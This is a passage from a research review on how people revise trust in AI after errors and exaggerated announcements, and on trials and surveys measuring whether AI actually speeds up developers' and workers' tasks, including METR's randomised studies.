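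The 30% estimate can also be wrong. It comes from past models, and a developer's past failures are fair evidence about how often that developer succeeds. But if the technology improves until 60% of new models are real leaps, the sceptical listener in the fourth row should be at 0.61. A sceptic who keeps using the old figure will still be at 0.30, and may be right about the developer but years out of date about the model.

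### Opposite conclusions from the same news

Both listeners in the table become more confident after an announcement, but by different amounts. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, show that reasonable people can also move in opposite directions after seeing the same evidence. This can happen when the meaning of the evidence depends on another fact that they disagree about. In their chess example, Alice and Bob look at an unfinished game between Smith and Jones and agree that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing white, so she concludes that Smith is the stronger player. Bob thinks Smith is playing black, so he concludes that Jones is stronger.

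Jern and colleagues apply this to a well-known 1979 experiment. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same two studies, one finding that it deters crime and the other that it does not, and each side became surer of its original view. They suggest that this response, which psychologists had taken as plain irrationality, would be reasonable if readers assumed that researchers tend to find what they already believe and that most experts disagree with the reader. On their figures, a supporter who starts out 80% confident that the death penalty deters crime decides that the unwelcome study is probably the product of bias and ends at about 88%, while an opponent goes from 20% to 12%.

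Jern and colleagues claim only that the experiment cannot rule out that participants reasoned this way. When they simulated situations with suitable structures but random probabilities, opinions diverged in roughly 5% to 12% of cases, so rational divergence is possible but not usual. In the developer example, it would require a listener who thinks that loud announcements hide weak models. The same news lowers that listener's estimate to 0.18 and raises the trusting listener's to 0.59.

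Dorst's *Rational Polarization* points out a limit to this defence. On standard Bayesian assumptions, a person's present opinion must equal the average of the opinions they expect to hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. The trusting listener meets this condition. They have a 46% chance of moving to 0.59 because the developer announces a leap and a 54% chance of moving to 0.05 because it stays silent, which averages to their present 0.30. Someone who can already predict that the next release will lower their opinion of AI, whatever it turns out to be, does not meet the condition. Dorst thinks predictable polarisation can still be rational, but only if the standard assumptions are given up. Sceptics and enthusiasts who know beforehand how every release will change their opinion therefore cannot rely on the kind of argument Jern and colleagues make.

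### Why people drop an algorithm that beats them

The example assumes that people respond to errors as Bayes' rule requires. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies, with 2,367 participants in total, of how people actually respond. In the first study, participants used facts from real business students' applications, such as test scores and work experience, to predict how well the students had done relative to their classmates. A statistical formula made the same predictions from the same facts. First, some participants saw the formula's results on 15 students, some made their own predictions and saw how they had done, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own predictions or the formula's on ten more students, at a dollar for each prediction within five percentiles of the truth.

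Later studies changed the payment rule, replaced the task about students with one about ranking US states by airline passengers, or had participants choose between the formula and another person. The formula was more accurate than people in every study. People's average errors were 15% to 29% larger than the formula's for the students and 90% to 97% larger for the states. Yet participants who had seen the formula's results were less likely to choose it than those who had not. Of the 741 people who saw both the formula's results and a person's, 83% saw the formula do better. Even these people chose it less often than people who had never seen its results, although the difference was not statistically significant in one of the four studies that allowed the comparison.

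The researchers called this algorithm aversion, meaning that people avoid an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it does better than the human alternative. In the first study, though, watching the formula err seems to have made participants' opinion of it more accurate, which doesn't quite fit the usual summary that people are too hard on machines. Participants who had seen no results expected the formula to land within five percentiles of the actual result 47% of the time, while those who had watched only the formula expected 28%. The true rate was about 18%, based on what the formula would have earned.

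Participants were less realistic about themselves than about the formula. Even after seeing both sets of results, they expected their own predictions to be close enough 32% of the time, when the true rate was about 14%. In all four studies that varied what people saw, seeing the formula's predictions reduced confidence in it, but seeing human predictions reduced confidence in people in only one. Participants with equal confidence in both usually chose the human.

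If people's overconfidence in themselves is a large part of the problem, experience that exposes it should help. *Reducing algorithm aversion through experience* describes an experiment in which people predicted over 40 rounds whether a share price would rise or fall, and could use an algorithm that was right 70% of the time. They learned the outcome after each round and had money at stake. They became better at judging their own ability and used the algorithm more. The earlier study's fifteen practice predictions may have been too few for this to happen.

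Refusing the formula was clearly an error, because the formula stayed the same and participants had to accept all of its predictions or none. Someone who gives up on a chatbot after several bad answers is in a different position, because they can check an answer before using it, may have a better alternative, and haven't been shown scores for the chatbot and the alternative. If they do make a mistake, it is more likely to come later, when a new version replaces the one that failed and they don't try it.

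### Mistakes that people can see

Dietvorst and colleagues told participants the right answer after every prediction, so every error was visible, but many errors outside a laboratory are hard to see. *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes* (Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman, 2026) defines a blatant mistake as one that even people with little expertise confidently recognise. In four experiments, people relied less on an algorithm after seeing it make such mistakes. Blatant mistakes reduced reliance more than mistakes that were just as wrong but harder to spot, both with a predictive model in an estimation task and with a large language model in a reasoning task.

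In the same two tasks, participants avoided another person who made a blatant mistake much as they avoided the algorithm. The researchers also repeated an influential earlier study of algorithm aversion and found signs that blatant mistakes had contributed to its result. On this account, part of what looks like prejudice against machines is a general reluctance to take advice from anyone who has just said something obviously wrong. People may be more reluctant to take advice from machines simply because machines make more such mistakes, as with the car wash question.

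Dreyfuss and Raux argue that failing an easy task suggests low ability, while Müller-Trede and colleagues stress that people can confidently recognise such a mistake. The two explanations differ when a model fails an easy task and nobody notices, for example by copying one wrong figure into a long table. If trust depends on whether people see the mistake, that error does not reduce it.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* that hidden errors can leave trust undiminished. Students answered 30 tricky two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability, and got about half right. They then discussed five of the questions, for up to five minutes each, with an adviser. This was the language model GPT-4.5, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. For some students it argued for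 the right answer on the first four questions, and for others it argued for the wrong answer every time.

In the third experiment, with 420 students, the fifth question was the one that each student had answered correctly with most confidence, and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. The percentage of students who gave in depended on whether they had found out the right answers to the earlier questions:

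| | Adviser right four times | Adviser wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Students learned the right answers | 67% | 21% |
| Students did not | 38% | 48% |

Students who learned the right answers clearly took the adviser's record into account. Without that feedback, an adviser that had been wrong every time was at least as persuasive as one that had been right every time (the difference between 38% and 48% could be due to chance). In an earlier experiment without feedback, in which students felt unsure about the last question, the figures for the two advisers were 90% and 89%.

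Unlike the sceptical listener in the example, the students had high trust in the adviser from the first conversation, and their trust fell only when they learned of errors. The researchers had expected them to start out wary and let the adviser earn their trust. The finding fits the algorithm aversion studies, where people also began with a high opinion of the formula and lost it after seeing the results. Both sets of experiments suggest that people place a lot of trust in a system they have not seen fail.

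Four good answers from the adviser were enough for 67% of these students to abandon a correct answer they had been about 95% confident in. This is a warning to enthusiasts, because a short record of success misled the students just as a short record of failure might mislead a sceptic. The percentages are a poor guide to how often people adopt false answers in daily use, because the adviser was arguing to deceive, which ordinary chatbots are not meant to do, and psychology students doing an online experiment had little to lose by giving in. The effect of feedback is more likely to apply there, because the researchers assigned it at random.

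Students who saw the adviser's errors were also poor at explaining them. In the first experiment, those with the consistently wrong adviser rated honest error and deliberate deception as about equally likely. A developer's false announcement is ambiguous in the same way, since it may come from hype or a sincere mistake. Unlike the listeners in the example, real listeners don't know how often each kind of developer is wrong and have to guess.

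People often don't notice when an AI system overstates its certainty. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), participants worked with an AI that attached a confidence level to its predictions. Only 26% of those with an overconfident AI noticed that its confidence was too high. Misuse, meaning reliance on the AI when it was wrong, averaged 41% among participants with the overconfident AI, compared with 28% among those whose AI stated its confidence accurately.

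### Whether people are harder on machines

People lose trust in an algorithm that makes mistakes, but this doesn't show whether they generally prefer human judgement. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (Qin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) combined 163 studies, with 82,078 participants in total. It found that people preferred AI only when they thought both that it was more capable than humans at the task and that the task didn't need to take account of an individual's circumstances. In those cases, they preferred AI by an average of 0.27 standard deviations. Otherwise, they preferred humans by 0.50 standard deviations.

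MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* reports that people tend to prefer AI for predicting a product's sales or estimating a painting's age. They resist it for diagnosing skin cancer or recommending films, even where it performs as well as people, because they want someone to consider them individually.

This evidence suggests that people's beliefs about AI's capability matter a good deal, so a convincing demonstration or an embarrassing failure might change their preference. The meta-analysis cannot show this directly, because it compared study settings using coders' ratings of how capable people would think AI was in each one. It did not test whether changing a person's belief about capability would change their preference.

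A second meta-analysis, *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025), suggests that resistance is fading. It covered 440 effect sizes from two decades of experiments on consumers. On average, people responded to AI slightly less favourably, by 0.21 standard deviations, but the gap had almost disappeared in the most recent years and was smaller in more realistic experiments. The trend was clearest for judgements of performance and competence. Qin and colleagues found that appreciation was stronger for robots than for software, while Zehnle and colleagues found that people responded most negatively to robots. The two analyses measured different things, so they probably can't support a simple ranking of which machines people like.

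Familiarity may explain part of the trend. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, asked 594 people to judge a college admissions system that had missed 16 of 30 students who later failed to graduate. Some read that a human officer had made the errors, others that an algorithm had. The researchers also varied which of the two the college had used for the past ten years. Participants rated the seriousness of the errors from 1 to 6:

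| | Human made the errors | Algorithm made the errors |
|---|---|---|
| College normally uses humans | 4.23 | 5.01 |
| College normally uses algorithms | 4.60 | 4.91 |

People judged the algorithm more harshly than the human, but the gap fell from 0.78 points to 0.31 when algorithms were the normal choice. Most of that change came from harsher judgements of the human, while opinions of the algorithm barely moved. People seem to excuse whichever option they are used to. If so, the double standard will shrink as AI becomes ordinary, even if people become no more tolerant of its mistakes.

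People also turn down a machine's help for reasons other than its errors. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2025) lists five causes, including harsher reactions to algorithmic errors, a wish to decide for oneself and a moral dislike of judgement by algorithms. A more accurate model would not address the last two. Someone who rejects AI because they want to make their own decisions may have an accurate view of what it can do.

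### What raised expectations do

Exaggerated claims can affect people's opinion of a product even if nobody exposes them, because they change what people expect. In 2020, Pranav Khadpe and colleagues studied this with a chatbot secretly run by human operators. They described it to participants using metaphors that implied different levels of competence, and the operators did not know which metaphor each participant had seen. After using the chatbot, people who had expected less of it rated it more highly. But in a further study, descriptions that promised more competence made people keener to try the system. A company that overpromises may therefore gain users and then disappoint them.

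People can be disappointed by a system only if they can see how well it does. *Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (2024) gave people fictitious predictions about their own behaviour, supposedly from an AI, and they rated the predictions as valid, reliable and useful. People with a favourable attitude to AI believed them more strongly. This result probably differs from the chatbot one because people can easily judge a chatbot's help with a task as it happens, while a prediction about their own behaviour is open to interpretation. If so, inflated claims would help a product most when its users can't easily judge how well it works.

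In the airline study by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants with no experience of the task expected the formula to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it ranked only six correctly. Those who had seen its results still expected 15 or 16. When the researchers asked a similar group how the formula had performed, the average answer was close to "as expected". Disappointment therefore may not explain participants' aversion to the formula, since people can apparently hold an impossible standard without feeling let down.

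Expectations may also alter what a chatbot produces. Hilden's *The assumptions you bring into conversation with an AI bot* reports on research involving Pat Pataranutaporn of the MIT Media Lab. The research found that people's prior beliefs about an AI consistently affected their experience of it, partly because chatbots tend to give answers that match a user's expectations. A hopeful user and a suspicious one may therefore have different conversations with the same model, and each will have first-hand evidence for the view they started with.

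### False alarms and past exaggeration

A developer that announces breakthroughs too often may most closely resemble a weather service that issues too many warnings. In 2009 the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes in the United States killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of past warnings had been false alarms. This is consistent with people learning to ignore warnings, but the study was not an experiment, and the areas differ in other ways.

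Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn later tested the effect of false alarms in a laboratory, where participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads against ice. People followed advice less when it had produced many false alarms, but a modest cut in false alarms made little difference. When the forecast included the probability of freezing, people followed the advice more and made better decisions. Probabilities also make it easier to judge a forecaster fairly, because a 30% chance of ice was not a false statement if no ice formed, but product announcements rarely include them.

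Weather warnings are only loosely comparable to claims about AI. Weather services warn of dangers and may accept many false alarms to avoid missing a disaster, while developers mostly announce good news about their own products. A town also gets many warnings of the same kind and sees clearly within hours whether each was right, but people may argue for months about whether a new model was the leap its developer described.

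Evidence from AI marketing suggests that exaggerated claims do not always damage trust. In *AI-washing*, Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla (2025) had 401 Americans read about a fictitious health insurer whose cover had turned out to be worse than they had hoped. The insurer either claimed to use AI or denied it, and participants then learned whether this was true. They thought worse of the company and felt betrayed when it had falsely denied using AI, but falsely claiming to use it did no measurable harm. The researchers had predicted this, reasoning that consumers have come to expect companies to boast about AI.

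The invented example gives a similar result. A false announcement lowers the trusting listener's belief in the next one by 23 points, but lowers the sceptic's by only four, because the sceptic had allowed for hype from the start. When everyone expects exaggeration, one more case changes few opinions. However, the insurer's boast was about whether it used AI at all, and participants were judging an insurance company rather than a model.

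A brief search found no study that directly measures how a developer's past overclaiming changes people's judgement of its next model. The link is inferred from findings that people discount unreliable warnings, adjust to an adviser's record if they learn about it, and lose confidence in systems they see fail. The inference is reasonable, but none of those experiments had a company exaggerate one model and then release another. Accounts of real releases, such as GPT-5 and Claude Mythos, can record people citing old disappointments, but not what those people would have thought without them.

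Researchers could easily test whether distrust of a developer affects how people judge its new model. They could show all participants the same answers from the model, vary only what participants read about the developer's earlier announcements, and ask how much they believe the new announcement and how good the answers are. A bad record should lower belief in the announcement. If it also lowered ratings of answers that participants could check for themselves, they would be mistakenly treating distrust of the developer as evidence about the model.

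### Whether a new version gets a fresh start

How far a bad experience spreads depends on whether people attach it to one product, one company or AI in general. *First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments* (Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment from April 2023, when many people had never used a chatbot. Some of the 220 participants had a short conversation with a chatbot that ran on GPT-3.5, and the rest did not. The conversation made people enjoy the chatbot more, fear it less and judge its abilities more critically. Their fear of AI also fell in familiar areas such as medicine, but not in more abstract ones, and their hopes for what AI might do for society stayed the same.

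A first encounter therefore mostly changed people's opinions of the specific system they had used. This is mildly reassuring, since a bad first impression of one system may not affect opinions of others much. However, the experiment measured feelings more than estimates of ability, and a short, pleasant conversation may affect opinions of other systems less than an infuriating one would. The result also leaves open the case that matters most here, in which a product keeps its name while the model behind it changes. Users could apply their opinion of one version of ChatGPT to the next without forming an opinion about AI in general.

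People may be slow to revise such judgments because they think machines don't change. Participants in the studies by Dietvorst and colleagues rated humans well above the formula at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. Someone who believes this has a reason to forgive a person but not a machine, because the person may do better next time.

Believing that an algorithm can learn seems to make people more willing to use it. In *Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025), Chacon, Kausel and colleagues ran five studies in which 1,167 people could use an algorithm or its advice in financial or health tasks, with real money at stake. People used the algorithm more when it was labeled as learning. Once the advice had improved past a certain level of accuracy, use also grew faster with the label than without it. In a smaller project, Sun (2020) found that people lost trust in an algorithm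 after seeing it err, but regained it when the algorithm could learn from its errors.

A learning label is also a claim by the seller, and it could increase the use of a system that isn't improving. A label for a language model would need careful wording because a chatbot that accepts a correction may use it for the rest of the conversation, but the underlying model does not usually change until the company trains or releases another version. "This product learns" would lead users to expect the chatbot not to repeat earlier mistakes. "A new model replaced the old one on this date" would be more accurate, and people who had given up on the product would learn from it that their evidence was out of date. The studies of learning labels did not test whether such a notice would get those people to try again.

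## Whether people can tell how much AI helps their own work

People who use AI every day at work can't easily tell how much time it saves them. They know their field and have seen hundreds of AI answers, but they would also need to know how long the same work would have taken without AI. They almost never find out, because nobody does the same job twice, so they have to guess.

A randomised trial can estimate how long work would have taken without AI. If a coin flip decides which tasks people may use AI for, the two sets of tasks should be alike on average, so a large difference in time is probably due to the AI. The speedup is how much less time a task takes when people may use AI than when they may not.

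### METR's trial of early 2025

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, ran such a trial from February to June 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, describe its 16 participants as experienced programmers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. On average they had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had over a million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour. The trial went as follows:

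1. Each developer listed real work that their project needed, such as fixing a bug, in pieces of no more than about two hours.
2. For each task, the developer forecast how long it would take with AI and without it.
3. A simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI on that task.
4. The developer did the work, usually while recording their screen, and submitted it for the project's normal review.
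5. The developer reported the time spent, including any changes that the reviewer asked for.
6. At the end of the study, each developer estimated how much AI had changed their times.

Because the developers defined the tasks before the coin flip, AI could not make them look more productive by producing longer code or splitting one job into several. When allowed AI, they could use any tool, or none. They mostly chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were frontier models at the time.

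They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. METR also asked 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts to predict the result. The last column below applies each figure to a task that takes 100 minutes without AI:

| | Change in time when AI was allowed | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 61 |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% | 62 |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 76 |
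| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 80 |
| Measured | +19% | 119 |

The measured slowdown has a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. It is adjusted for task difficulty because the tasks randomly assigned to AI happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts. Without the adjustment, the slowdown would be 34%.

The screen recordings show that with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting, waiting, reviewing the output and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five: the developers were too optimistic about AI, they already knew their projects very well, the projects were large and complex, the AI was unreliable, and it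 lacked knowledge that contributors share but have never written down. The team cautions that the sample was too small to test these one by one.

The developers' optimism matters most here because they were always free to work without the AI. Being allowed to use it should not have slowed down anyone who knew when it helped and cared only about speed. Yet the labelled recordings show that the developers used it in about 84% of the tasks where they could. Some said that working with AI took less effort, so they might have accepted part of the slowdown in exchange, but they didn't know that it was slowing them down.

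### What follows about other people's estimates

The trial is better evidence that people misjudge how much AI helps them than that AI slows them down. The interval for the slowdown goes as low as 2%, which is close to no effect. But the developers believed AI had cut their time by 20%, which is 22 points away from even that low estimate.

Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without), so they could tell a long task from a short one. But they misjudged how much difference AI made, and many hours of using it only moved their estimate from 24% to 20%. The outside experts, who had not done the tasks, were further off. This suggests that the error came partly from a shared expectation about AI, and not just from something misleading about the experience of using it.

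METR's 40-point gap between estimated and measured speedup is an average from one trial of 16 developers, so it would be a mistake to subtract it from everyone else's estimates. Each developer did about 15 tasks, with and without AI combined, which is too few to measure one person's speedup reliably. The trial therefore can't show which of the developers misjudged their own speedup, or whether a web designer or a lawyer misjudges theirs.

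Becker and colleagues also warned from the start against assuming that the slowdown would apply in other settings. They thought the same tools might well speed up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code, and that later models might speed up these developers too. In an early test on some of the same projects, agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a solution but left out required tests and documentation. So the models could already do much of the work, even though using them did not save these developers time.

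### The second trial

METR started a new trial in August 2025 with newer tools, and in February 2026 it announced that the data were unreliable. The main reason, according to Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, was that more developers were declining to take part because they did not want to work without AI.

The trial had 57 developers and over 800 tasks. According to METR (2026), the ten developers returning from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (interval −38% to +9%), and the 47 new ones took 4% less (−15% to +9%). Both intervals include zero, so these results alone are consistent with either a sizeable speedup or a small slowdown.

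METR lost many of the most informative tasks, in addition to the people who stayed away. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but that would take twenty hours without it.

In an invented example, a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour without AI. AI makes no difference to seven of them and cuts the other three to 12 minutes each. With AI, all ten take 7.6 hours instead of ten, a 24% reduction in time. If the developer submits only the seven unaffected tasks to a trial, even a perfectly run trial would show no speedup.

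For this reason, METR thinks its estimates are probably too low. That reasoning depends on developers being able to tell which tasks AI helps with most. In the first trial they misjudged how much AI helped on average, but they could still be right about which tasks it helps with more, and the example of two hours against twenty is hard to explain as a misperception. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, though it calls its data only very weak evidence of how much.

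Other problems make the result harder to interpret. Some participants were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. People who ran several agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked, found it hard to say how long a task had taken. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged people from taking part regardless of their views on AI.

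Someone who turns down paid work because it must be done without AI clearly values AI a lot, but the first trial gives good reason not to treat that choice as a measure of speed. One participant compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber, but people take cars for comfort as well as speed.

### Speed and value

Even an accurate figure for time saved does not show how much more someone achieves, because people change what they do when some tasks become cheap. METR (2026) distinguishes three ways to measure the gain:

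- On old tasks: how much less time the work a person did before AI would take now.
- On new tasks: how much longer the work a person does now would have taken before AI.
- In value: how much more the person's output is worth, allowing for the change in what they do.

In METR's example, an engineer spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code), each of which takes an hour. AI then halves the time a pull request takes but doesn't speed up documents. The engineer still spends four hours on each kind of work, and now produces four documents and eight pull requests.

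The old day's work would now take six hours instead of eight, a gain of 33%. The new day's work would once have taken 12 hours instead of eight, a gain of 50%. The gain in value depends on how well extra pull requests make up for a lack of extra documents. METR assumes that

value = √(documents × pull requests)

which rises from 4 to about 5.7, or 41%. In a second example, a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it:

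| | AI makes pull requests 2 times as fast | AI makes pull requests 5 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Gain on old tasks | 33% | 67% |
| Gain in value | 41% | 124% |
| Gain on new tasks | 50% | 200% |

The three answers differ more when AI's speedup varies more from task to task. Two engineers with identical jobs and tools could truthfully report gains of 67% and 200%, depending on which days they had in mind.

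The extreme case is what METR calls "Cadillac tasks", which people do only because AI has made them quick. An elaborate chart that would have taken a week by hand and now takes an hour counts as a large time saving on new tasks, even if nobody would have spent the week on it. In *Formal Uplift*, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) derive the ordering of the three measures from a model in which people divide their time to produce as much value as possible. METR notes that real people divide their time according to the speedup they perceive, so the ordering may not hold if they misjudge how much AI helps.

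### What technical workers report

METR used this distinction in a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, mostly software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. The median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast. When METR asked about value in three different ways, the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times. So even by the respondents' own estimates, much of the extra speed did not become extra value.

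The median respondent also thought that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and expected it to do so by 2.5 in March 2027. March 2025 falls within METR's first trial, in which developers also believed that AI was helping. The respondents were mostly different people from those developers and did different work, so they may have been right, but remembering a gain is weak evidence that it happened.

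METR itself doubts that the gains were as large as respondents reported. It examined the seven respondents who had reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Two more made claims that did not fit what METR knew of agents, and two gave too little detail to judge. The last probably had agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought this was a gain in speed or quantity more than in value. The sample is also far from representative, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to answer.

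METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR offers four possible reasons: knowing about the first trial makes their estimates more accurate, knowing about it makes them correct too far, they do a different kind of work, or they are less able to shift their time to tasks where AI helps most. METR weakly favors the first reason, which is also the most flattering to METR, but the survey can't distinguish between the four. Telling a random half of respondents about the first trial would show whether knowing about it lowers people's estimates. Finding out whether the lower estimates were more accurate would require measuring the respondents' work.

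A prototype from METR comes closer to such a measurement. METR took 5,305 records of sessions that seven of its staff had with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in January 2026. A language model read a summary of each session and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the successful parts by hand. METR divided this estimate by the time the person had actually spent, counting every ten-minute window in which they typed at least one message. The resulting ratios ranged from about 1.5 to 13 across the seven people.

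METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound on the real gain, for three reasons. The figures leave out everything people did without Claude Code. Someone who is four times as fast for half the day, and no faster for the rest, gets through only 2.5 times as much work. The figures also include "Cadillac tasks", which people would not have done without AI. In a sample of eight pull requests, the person who wrote them would not have done about half the work without it. Finally, the model's time estimates were usually longer than the 34 human estimates METR compared them with.

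When METR asked several of the staff how much faster Claude Code had made them that day, all their answers were below the calculated speedup. In the first trial, by contrast, people's estimates were too high. Because the calculation is so generous, the staff's answers may have been about right, or still too high. The person with the highest calculated speedup usually had two or more agents running at once, while the others mostly ran one. The first trial, which timed tasks separately, was not designed to capture gains from running several agents at once.

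### Predictions about everyday tasks

The METR studies covered specialists doing complex work. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked the same question about tasks that anyone can do in under five minutes, such as adding 27 and 56, finding a spelling mistake or writing a thank-you message. Their three studies had 2,691 participants in total and used a chatbot running GPT-4o.

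In the second study, one sample predicted how long the tasks would take with and without AI, and another did the tasks, with random assignment to one or the other:

| | Without AI | With AI | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 99.0 seconds | 43.3 seconds | 55.7 seconds |
| Actual | 93.7 seconds | 86.2 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

People predicted their unaided times well but thought the AI would be about twice as fast as it was. They expected much less from human help, predicting a saving of only about 11 seconds when the helper was "another participant" whom the researchers described as highly intelligent.

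People spent most of their time with AI writing the prompt, which took 49 seconds on average, compared with 38 for dealing with the answer. AI made people ten seconds slower on the easier tasks, which implies that it saved roughly 25 seconds on the harder ones. People also overestimated how much mental effort AI would save, but this error was smaller. They predicted a reduction of 0.90 points on a seven-point scale, and the actual reduction was 0.62. A user who says AI makes small jobs easier may therefore be right, even if AI doesn't make those jobs quicker.

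The third study tested whether experience corrects the mistake. Participants were randomly assigned to do two tasks with AI or alone, then chose whether to use AI for two easy tasks. Those who had started with AI chose it for 44.5% of the later tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. They were also less inclined to agree that the easy tasks were faster to do alone, although participants who used AI for those tasks took about seven seconds longer than those who did not.

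Experience made people's judgement worse here but better in the trivia and share-price experiments described earlier, probably because of feedback. Participants in those experiments learned after each round how they and the machine had done, while Yu and colleagues timed people with a hidden clock. METR's developers also lacked full feedback. They knew how long each task had taken, with or without AI, but never saw how long it would have taken the other way.

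Some of the extra AI use may be inertia, since participants made their choice right after the practice. They also had no particular reason to hurry. About half of the people who made predictions also did some of the tasks, but the researchers compared only the averages of the two samples, so the study does not show how wrong any individual was. A faster model would shorten the wait for an answer, but people would still have to type the question.

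### What workplace records add

Records of what people did at work cover far more people than the trials, and over longer periods. But the people in them weren't randomly assigned to use AI or not, so the records are weaker evidence that AI caused a change.

*Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two years of logs, ending in October 2024, from 400 programmers who came to use an AI assistant regularly and 400 who never used it. Monthly typing grew by 587 characters each month among AI users and by 75 among the others. AI users' deletions also grew much faster, and they switched back to the editor from other windows increasingly often, while the others did so less over time. In a separate survey of 62 programmers who used AI, 82% said they had become more productive, but half saw no change in how much they edited their code and 53% saw none in how often they switched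 context. The survey and the logs covered different people, so they can't show that anyone misjudged their own work. But the comparison suggests that people notice the extra output more readily than the extra rework.

The largest gains in these records took months to appear. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. A developer's number of pull requests rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising as they used it more. By April 2026, the company's output per head had nearly doubled. At most a fifth of the increase came from working more days, and the pull requests became larger, so developers were not just splitting up their work. Models improved over the same months, so it is hard to say how much of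 the gain came from practice. Still, a trial that ends after a few weeks could miss much of the gain.

The same study shows why developers can be right that AI speeds up their own work but still overestimate how much it helps overall. Each reviewer had to handle about twice as many pull requests, so colleagues spent some of the time that developers saved. Human reviewers also increasingly approved code without comment. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found a similar bottleneck across 718 firms. Agents made coding more productive, but reviews took longer and more changes needed revision, so the gains did not fully reach the firms' software output. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes a study that likewise found that developers with AI write much more code, but the amount of software they release increases less.

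How much someone uses AI is a poor guide to how much they produce. Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, linked five weeks of agent use to the work of 404 engineers at the software company JetBrains. They measured use in tokens, the small units of text that models process and companies pay for. In weeks when an engineer used twice as many tokens, they made only about 10% more commits, which are saved changes to the code. Engineers also used agents for research, analysis and planning, which produce no commits, so the remaining tokens weren't necessarily wasted.

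Counting code has the opposite weakness, as a dispute about Anthropic's figures shows. The company reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, worked out what this might mean for a researcher's total output. If coding took a share β of their time before AI, and code output has grown by a factor *M*, a standard economic model gives

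gain in total output = *M*^β

With *M* = 8 and β = 0.5, the gain is 2.8 times. But in METR's first trial, developers who could use AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task, and took longer. If AI-written code is 1.8 times as long for the same job, *M* falls to 4.4 and the gain to about 2.1 times. Kwa's best guess is around 2.5 times, not counting any help AI gives outside coding. In a separate survey in March 2026, Anthropic's staff put their median gain at four times.

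Satisfaction ratings are even harder to translate into time saved. In *Beyond the Commit* (2026), 86% of 2,898 engineers were satisfied with the assistant GitHub Copilot, yet around 60% reported saving less than an hour. Surveys also disagree about whether time savings are growing or shrinking. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) describes a survey by the software company Atlassian in which the share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week dropped from 68% to 26% in a year. METR's respondents thought their gains had grown over roughly the same period. The tools did not get worse in that time, so Atlassian's respondents may have become more realistic, or the survey may have reached different people.

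*Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of 45 papers and reports on coding assistants, found that results based on people's perceptions were more positive than those based on objective measurement. This fits METR's first trial and the study by Yu and colleagues, and makes chance a less likely explanation for either.

### Trials with agents

Most experiments on AI and productivity used tools that complete a line of code or answer questions in a chat. In METR's 2025 trial, developers could also use Cursor's agent, which could edit files and run commands. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) therefore slightly overstates the case when it describes the whole literature, including METR's trial, as limited to completion and chat. But Cursor's agent ran on models from early 2025, before the change in coding agents that impressed Karpathy.

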